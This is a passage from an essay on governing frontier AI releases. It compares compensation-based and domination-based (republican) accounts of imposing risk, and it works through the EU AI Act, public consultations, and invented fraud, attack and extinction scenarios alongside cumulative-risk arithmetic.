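The European Union has stronger powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on the providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's availability in Europe or have the provider withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of $50 billion could therefore owe

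3% × $50 billion = $1.5 billion,

or 1,500 times California's maximum for a single violation.

A developer can't change the Act, and breaking it could be very expensive. Outsiders have less influence over what happens to a particular model. Companies that build products on a model have a right to complain to the Commission about its provider, and a panel of scientists can issue formal alerts about dangerous models. A member of the public can write to the authorities, but if the Commission decides not to act, she will struggle to challenge that decision in the EU's courts. They generally require individuals to show that a decision concerns them directly and individually. A developer that the Commission fines can easily show this, but a patient probably can't, because she shares her risk with 450 million other Europeans.

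The Act's reach is also limited. Like the Product Liability Directive, it applies to what companies put on the European market, so it may not cover a developer's internal agents. Even if the Commission had a model withdrawn from Europe, a thief elsewhere could still use it against a European bank.

| Arrangement | Can the developer change the rule alone? | Does breaking it cost anything? | Can outsiders contest a release? | Are people abroad represented? |
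|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Yes | Reputation, and a fine where a law like California's applies | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Largely, by choosing them and setting their access | Reputation | No, though they may learn more about the risk | No |
| White House accord | It can leave, and the signatories set the standards together | Reputation, perhaps an investigation | No | No |
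| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Not the law, but it writes its own framework | Yes, but the fines in California and New York are small for a large developer | No, though officials may sue | No |
| EU AI Act | No | Yes, up to 3 percent of turnover | Only indirectly, through officials and experts | Europeans are, other foreigners are not |

The arrangements can reinforce one another. METR's findings could give the Commission evidence it would otherwise lack, and California can fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise. But even together they give outsiders no direct way to contest a release.

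### What happened when somebody asked the public

In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked a representative sample of a thousand Americans to choose repeatedly between pairs of statements about how to make AI safe. The project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports that participants cared more about good oversight than about any particular danger. Of the 136 statements, the one they ranked highest was about the danger of relying on technology that people don't understand, and the one they ranked lowest was a call to scrap regulation and let AI "run wild".

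The five most popular statements all came from participants rather than the organisers, which suggests that people had something to add. But the organisers had removed statements they considered impossible to act on, such as one saying that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. Participants could therefore say how they wanted companies to make AI safe, but not that they didn't want AI.

OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results and respond, which committed it to very little. It kept that agreement by sending representatives to a discussion with six of the participants and replying in two paragraphs that mostly listed work it was already doing.

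Anthropic went further the same year. With the same organisation, it asked about a thousand Americans to help write principles for a chatbot and trained an experimental model on the result. It later added one principle from the exercise, about respect for people with disabilities, to those that guide its commercial model. The public's influence on that product was slight and depended on Anthropic's decision to allow it.

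Governments have been no more willing to bind themselves to the public's recommendations. In 2024, during its presidency of the EU Council, Belgium invited 60 randomly selected residents to deliberate about AI, but no government had to follow their recommendations. In the United States, a task force that Trump created in October 2026 is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and report within 120 days. None of these exercises gave participants the power to stop or delay a release.

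Citizens' assemblies have had more influence on other subjects, and much seems to depend on what happens to their recommendations. In Ireland, 99 randomly selected citizens recommended in 2017 that the country allow abortion. Parliament then put the constitutional ban to a referendum, and 66 percent voted to remove it. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter". He immediately rejected three of its 149 proposals, and the government and parliament weakened many others. The Irish assembly had no more legal power than the French one, but the referendum that followed it was binding.

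### What contestation would take

Suppose a developer had to submit its evaluators' findings to an independent regulator before it could release a model with dangerous capabilities. The regulator would publish a proposed decision with its reasons, leaving out details that would help criminals. Anyone exposed to the risk could object. A group of Kenyan hospitals might argue, for example, that the developer had tested the model only against well-defended American networks. The regulator would have to answer, and an appeal body could suspend the release if the answer was inadequate. A citizens' assembly might recommend how much risk the regulator should tolerate, and the legislature would have to vote on its recommendation.

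Much of this already exists outside AI. Canada's nuclear regulator pays for members of the public to take part in its hearings, which helps people who couldn't otherwise afford experts. The Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, requires governments to consult people in neighbouring countries about projects that could cause serious environmental harm across the border, such as nuclear power stations. Those people must get the same chance to take part as people in the country where the project is planned.

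The treaty doesn't give the neighbours a veto, and the United States signed but never ratified it. It was also designed for projects that have neighbours, whereas a frontier model may endanger people in every country. A single global hearing for each release would be unmanageable. Foreign governments or associations, such as a federation of hospitals, could speak for many people at once, but a patient would gain little if her government ignored her. An international appeal body would represent people abroad better, but developers' home governments would have to accept its rulings, and they show little sign of wanting to.

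### Would the state become the new master?

A regulator that can stop a release has power over the developer and its customers. A government could use that power to punish a company that had criticised the president, or to reserve the best models for its intelligence agencies. It might also approve a dangerous model because the army wanted it. Outsiders would then be subject to the decisions of a government instead of a company, and a government can also imprison people and use military force.

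Pettit answers that a state doesn't dominate its citizens if they share control over it on equal terms. Actual states meet that condition to very different degrees, so it is better to apply the four checks to the regulator than to trust it because it is public. Could a minister change the licensing rules alone? Would officials face consequences for breaking them? Could both the developer and the people exposed challenge a decision in court, and could foreigners do so too? The American scheme with unpublished rules does badly on these questions, which is a reason to publish the rules rather than to leave the decision with the companies.

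Narrowing an authority's power also limits the harm it can do. One that can only delay or restrict the release of models above a certain level of danger can do much less harm than one that can direct what companies build. But the objection remains strong for people abroad. Even with better courts in Washington, an American regulator answerable only to Americans could expose Kenyans to whatever risks Americans found worthwhile.

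### Too ignorant and too slow?

Most people don't know how AI models work. In the Collective Intelligence Project's discussion, even a regular chatbot user had assumed he could teach a model by talking to it, until somebody explained that models don't generally learn from conversations that way. People who know so little might ban something harmless or allow something terrible.

Estimating how likely a model is to help someone make a weapon takes expertise, but deciding whether a faster cure or a cheaper service is worth that risk is a judgment about what matters, and a nurse may make it as well as a programmer. Jurors decide technical cases after hearing experts from both sides. The two tasks are hard to separate when experts' estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, because the public would then also have to decide which experts to believe. However, a chief executive making the decision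 would also have to choose which experts to believe, and would have a financial stake in the answer.

The objection about speed is more serious, because people can die while a regulator deliberates. Suppose a model would save 100 lives a month, and a month's review would remove half of a one-in-1,000 chance that it kills a million people. The review would save

1/2 × 1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 500 lives

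on average, five times as many as the delay would cost. If the chance of disaster were one in 10,000, the review would save only 50 and would do more harm than good. A fixed waiting period for every release would therefore be a mistake, and minor updates should probably face no review at all.

Regulators can also move fast when they have to. In 2020 the American medicines regulator authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine for emergency use three weeks after the manufacturer applied, and held a public meeting of outside experts in between. It could do so because it already understood the trial design and had scientists ready to read the results. An AI regulator with no staff and no agreed tests would take much longer. Evaluators already working inside the AI laboratories could shorten the wait, since they would know the model before the developer asked to release it.

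## What do the two accounts say about the same deployment?

A regulator with good evaluators and a fast procedure would still have to decide which releases to allow and on what terms. Under the compensation account, a developer may leave residual risk with outsiders if it pays them for the risk or the harm. Under the domination account, the developer may not do so while those outsiders have no control over its power to endanger them. Applying both accounts to the same releases makes it easier to see how much they disagree.

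### Three invented releases

Every figure in these three cases is invented.

- The fraud release is a model that criminals use to write convincing messages. They take $3,000 each from 10,000 people who never used the model, a total of $30 million. The developer makes a profit of $300 million.
- The attack release creates a 1-in-10,000 chance each year that somebody uses the model to kill 100,000 people.
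- The extinction release has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth.

The expected tolls of the two deadly releases are

- attack release: 100,000 × 1/10,000 = 10 deaths a year
- extinction release: 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000 deaths

Each release can happen under one of four regimes, depending on whether the developer pays and whether the people exposed control the decision. In a paid regime, the developer sets money aside beforehand and fully compensates for any loss that money can make good. For deaths, it either compensates the families or pays everyone exposed in advance. In a controlled regime, a body answerable to the people exposed, including those abroad, can change, delay or stop the release, and the arrangement passes all four checks on arbitrary power.

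| Regime | Fraud release | Attack release | Extinction release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid, uncontrolled | Compensation: wrong. Domination: wrong | Compensation: wrong. Domination: wrong | Compensation: disputed. Domination: wrong |
| Paid, uncontrolled | Compensation: permissible. Domination: wrong, but less so | Compensation: disputed. Domination: wrong | Compensation: disputed. Domination: wrong |
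| Unpaid, controlled | Compensation: wrong. Domination: no complaint | Compensation: wrong. Domination: no complaint | Compensation: disputed. Domination: no complaint |
| Paid, controlled | Compensation: permissible. Domination: no complaint | Compensation: disputed. Domination: no complaint |

"No complaint" means only that the release dominates nobody, since a fair body can still decide badly. "Wrong" on the domination account means there is a serious reason against the release, though large enough benefits might outweigh it.

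### When money can undo the harm

The fraud release is wrong on both accounts if the developer neither pays nor answers to anyone, but the remedy differs between them. Paying the victims would make up for the lost $3,000, but they would still need a hearing to have a say.

The accounts disagree if the developer pays but still decides alone. Each victim gets her $3,000 back and the developer keeps $270 million. She has no remaining objection on the compensation account, provided the developer took reasonable care. A republican would point out that the developer made the decision for her and can do the same with its next model. That complaint seems fairly weak, because the developer didn't act with complete impunity when it gave up a tenth of its profit, and most people can live much as before while they wait for $3,000. The complaint is stronger for a victim who misses a rent payment while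 she waits.

The two accounts also disagree if the people exposed control the decision but nobody compensates the victims. Suppose the body approves the release because the model gives billions of people free legal advice. The 10,000 victims had a fair chance to object, so the release doesn't dominate them, but they are each $3,000 poorer even though a tenth of the developer's profit would have repaid them all. A republican could reply that a body controlled by the people exposed would insist on compensation. It probably would if everybody feared becoming a victim, but only about one person in 800,000 becomes one, and people who feel safe may not insist.

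### A small chance of 100,000 deaths

With the attack release, the cost depends heavily on when the developer pays. Suppose people would accept $10 for a one-in-a-million risk of death, which is roughly the rate American agencies use to value small changes in safety. Each expected death then costs $10 million, so paying everyone in advance would cost

10 × $10 million = $100 million a year,

or about a cent per person on Earth. Paying the families $10 million for each death after an attack would cost

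100,000 × $10 million = $1 trillion.

A large developer could afford the advance payments, but after an attack it would not have enough money to pay a court judgment. Only a government could credibly guarantee the $1 trillion.

People who think payment can justify a risk may still disagree about this one. Ex ante contractualists could accept the one-cent payment, because each person's yearly risk is only 1 in 800 million if the danger is evenly spread. To Endörfer, accepting it would be callous towards the victims, and no sum makes up for a death. But he thinks ex post contractualists might discount harms that probably nobody will suffer, and the chance of an attack is only 1 in 10,000. How much to discount them is still debated, so the ex post view doesn't settle the case.

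Under the domination account, the case against an uncontrolled attack release is stronger than the case against an uncontrolled fraud release, because the people exposed could die and can't avoid the danger. Control also matters more to them, partly because the risk recurs every year. If terrorists seemed to be getting closer to an attack in the third year, the body could make the developer withdraw the model, whereas a payment in advance gives nobody that power. But a developer can't withdraw a model it has published for anyone to download, so in that case control would have to come before the release.

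Suppose the model also speeds up drug research and saves 200 lives a year. Endörfer's argument about ambulances would support the release, since more people would die without it. On the domination account, the 200 lives could outweigh the developer's lack of accountability, but *Dominating Risk Impositions* offers no way to compare the two.

### One chance in a million of killing everyone

The extinction release has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, 800 times that of the attack release in a year. Häggström would give that toll very serious weight, but hesitates to forbid a release for that reason alone, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. Some chances must be small enough to ignore. People cross streets even though doing so could in principle set off a global catastrophe, as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World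 War. Häggström puts the probability that crossing a street would do this above one in 10^30.

Paying everyone $10 in advance would cost $80 billion, which a very successful company might be able to raise. But the $10 reflects how people value small risks to their own lives when their families and everyone else would live on, so it is poor evidence of what they would accept for a risk to everybody.

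Contractualists have trouble condemning this release even if nobody pays, because an ex ante contractualist might allow a one-in-a-million risk to each person for fairly modest benefits.

If the developer decides alone, the deployment is clearly objectionable on the domination account. Häggström's precedent is the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945. Some physicists on the project had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Three of them concluded that this was very unlikely, but in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". The project was secret, so the public had no say. We now know that the atmosphere could not have ignited, but a republican can still object that a few people took the chance on everyone's behalf without knowing this. Häggström sees a similar pattern in the release of GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI released the model with a technical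 report in which the company judged that it probably could not yet replicate and gather resources on its own, and called for further research.

The hardest case is a release that risks extinction but has been approved by a fair body representing the whole world. The domination account then no longer gives grounds for objecting, though the body may still have made a terrible decision. Neither account gives the body a way to decide whether to approve such a release.

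Nor does either account give much weight to people who would never be born. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10^16 people could yet live on Earth. Counting them, the expected loss is

10^16 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 billion lives.

Häggström now considers this argument an impractical detour, because people alive today already have enough reason to object. Anyone who thinks future people matter a great deal will find both accounts incomplete.

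### Two percent at a time

If each release carried a one-in-a-million risk, the total risk would reach 2 percent after about 20,000 releases. Many estimates of the real danger are far higher, so judging releases one at a time could mislead us much sooner. Häggström shows this with the "Faust parameter", a term from Aaronson's *Should GPT exist?* for the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions.

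Aaronson's 2 percent is a price for one enormous prize. A new model usually offers much less, and the next one carries its own risk. If 2 percent is acceptable for GPT-5, Häggström points out, it would seem to be acceptable for GPT-6 as well, and for each new Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek model. If each release carries a separate 2 percent risk, the chance of having escaped disaster is

- after 34 releases: 0.98^34 ≈ 50.3 percent
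- after 35 releases: 0.98^35 ≈ 49.3 percent

After 35 releases, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive, even though no developer had ever exceeded 2 percent.

This calculation assumes that the risk from each release is independent of the others. If all the danger came from one flaw that every model shared, and the flaw would have appeared at the first release, then surviving that release would mean the others were safe too, and the total risk would stay at 2 percent. The actual total is probably between 2 percent and the calculated figure, because developers use similar methods but later models can do things that earlier ones could not.

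Someone who meant 2 percent as a limit for all 35 releases together would have to hold each one to

1 − 0.98^(1/35) ≈ 0.058 percent,

or about 1 in 1,700. They would also need to know in advance how many releases there would be.

### Who answers for the total?

Ziosi and colleagues find that even within a single company, safety frameworks tend to assess risks individually and often don't explain how to add them up. Adding up risks across companies is harder, partly because a company can judge its model against what its rivals have already released.

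*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* explains that a developer can compare its new model with a world without modern AI or with a world that already contains the most dangerous existing models. Suppose the yearly chance of a deadly attack was 1 in 100,000 before modern AI, and each of 20 models then adds 1 in 10,000. Each model adds very little compared with the models before it, but together they raise the yearly chance to about 1 in 500, which is 200 times what it was before modern AI. The paper finds that developers don't consistently specify which baseline they use, and recommends that they do.

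Under its safety framework, Microsoft considers how much a model adds to "currently available tools and information", including models that anyone can download. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this makes Microsoft's risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate. The comparison is reasonable for some purposes, since blocking one model protects nobody if criminals can easily use an equally good one. But every company can make the same argument by pointing to the others' models.

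This creates a serious problem for the compensation account. If five companies release interchangeable versions of the fraud model, a thief who used one could have used another, so his victim is no worse off than if that one company had held back its model. On Nozick's definition, each company owes her nothing, although together they have cost the victims $30 million. To avoid this, one has to compare the victims' situation with what it would have been if none of the five had released the model, and then divide the bill among the companies. California's supreme court similarly divided responsibility by market share in a 1980 case about a harmful drug whose victims couldn't tell which manufacturer's pills their mothers had taken. Under that rule, a company with 40 percent of the market for the fraud model would owe $12 million.

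Dividing the costs doesn't limit the total risk, because companies could keep adding releases as long as they paid. Ex post contractualism might limit it when the harm is death. If a single release has a 2 percent chance of disaster, the harm is probably not foreseeable in Endörfer's sense, but 200 independent releases like it would have about a 98 percent chance of causing at least one disaster. An ex post contractualist could therefore forbid the whole practice, even if each release looked acceptable on its own.

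On the domination account, outsiders need control over the total risk as well as over each release, and nobody currently decides what that total should be. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) suggests treating risk tolerance as a budget that a developer divides among different capabilities, guided by expert advice and its strategic priorities. But if each developer has its own budget, the total still grows with the number of developers, so one budget would have to cover them all. Ziosi and colleagues note that in American aviation, the federal regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than each company.

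Whoever held the budget would also have to decide whether companies could offset risks. Under the established risk management principle of "globally at least equivalent" safety, a risk can be acceptable if the organisation has reduced other risks by at least as much. Suppose the developer of the attack release also sold a security tool that prevented twelve deaths a year, against the ten expected from the model. An analyst who only counted deaths would approve the offset, because the total would fall by two. But if the ten deaths were in Nairobi and the twelve lives saved were in California, the offset would be wrong under both accounts, because the people of Nairobi would have received neither payment nor a say.

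### Liability as a check on power

The simplest way to combine the accounts is to use payment to control the developer, since a company loses some of its impunity when its victims can sue it. Victims can sue without waiting for an official to act, and foreigners can sometimes sue too, as the Tumbler Ridge families have done.

But the developer of the fraud release would pay $30 million to earn $300 million. It would reconsider only if it expected damages close to its profit, which could mean paying each victim about ten times her loss. Even then, the developer would still be the one to decide whether the profit was worth the damages.

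Liability also comes too late for the gravest risks. In 9,999 years out of 10,000, the attack release harms nobody, so nobody has a claim for damages. In the remaining year, the claims exceed what the developer can pay. Courts can sometimes order a party to stop a dangerous activity before it injures anyone, but they usually require strong evidence that harm is likely, which is hard to provide for a 1-in-10,000 risk.

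### Control first, then payment

Another combination reverses the order. The people exposed first decide, through a body that answers to them, whether a release may go ahead, and the developer then pays for whatever harm remains. This addresses the worry that compensation is just a fee for ignoring people, because they set it as a condition of their approval. For example, the body could require a $30 million fund for the fraud release. For the attack release, it might demand narrower access, money for hospitals and a government guarantee.

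The strongest objection is that a fair procedure may still load the risk on the same people. Suppose the attack would almost certainly hit one poorly defended city of five million. Each resident's yearly risk is then

1/10,000 × 100,000/5,000,000 = 1/500,000,

which is 1,600 times what it would be if the danger were spread evenly over the world. The residents have an equal vote, but they make up less than a tenth of one percent of humanity. Everyone else might approve one release after another. After fifty similar releases, each resident's risk would reach about 1 in 10,000 a year, the most that British regulators tolerate from a nuclear plant. Payment would help the survivors, but it couldn't restore the dead.

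A defender of the domination account could limit how much risk any group may bear, or give heavily exposed groups a veto. The limit seems the better choice, because a veto would let a small group block a model that saved many lives elsewhere. But the limit protects people by restricting what the body can decide, so it depends on an idea of fair shares. Hansson's questions about how risks and benefits are distributed supply that idea, but the domination account doesn't.

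Control can also harm people who have no part in the decision. Aaronson argues that opponents of nuclear power made it so slow and expensive to build that countries burned more fossil fuel instead, which made climate change worse. Factors such as construction overruns and cheap gas also held back nuclear power, but the example still shows that people who stop a project may protect themselves while harming others, including people not yet born.

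### Sorting releases by whether the harm is reparable

A third combination relies on payment where harm can be repaired, and prohibition or public authorisation where it cannot. The developer of the fraud release could go ahead if it had the money to repay the victims. The attack and extinction releases would be illegal unless a public body approved them. The body could then concentrate on the few releases that threaten many lives, and Hayenhjelm's reparability principle offers a rough guide to which releases need its approval.

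Models can be hard to classify. One that writes convincing messages for thieves might also help someone trick the staff of a power station. Somebody has to decide before release whether to treat it as a fraud risk or an attack risk, often on poor evidence. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that estimates for rare catastrophes may suggest a very broad range rather than a clear line. If the developer makes the decision, it can avoid public control by classifying its model's harms as reparable. The public body would therefore have to control the classification as well, which would give it at least a small role in nearly every release.

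Reparable harms can also add up to one that money can't repair. The same recommendations say that thresholds should account for compounding harms from smaller risks. Five hundred fraud releases would cost five million people $15 billion in total. Developers could repay all of it, but by then people might no longer trust any message from a bank, and refunds would not restore that trust.

For the extinction release, someone would still have to set the limit. Häggström doesn't give a number for his own Faust parameter, but he puts it far below the current risk. He wants developers to show convincingly, before deployment, that the danger is small. A public body could require this without first agreeing on how small the danger must be, but it would eventually need a number. If it asked everyone for their Faust parameter and chose the median, about half of humanity would have to live with a limit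 higher than their own. If it chose the lowest answer, one person could again veto the release.
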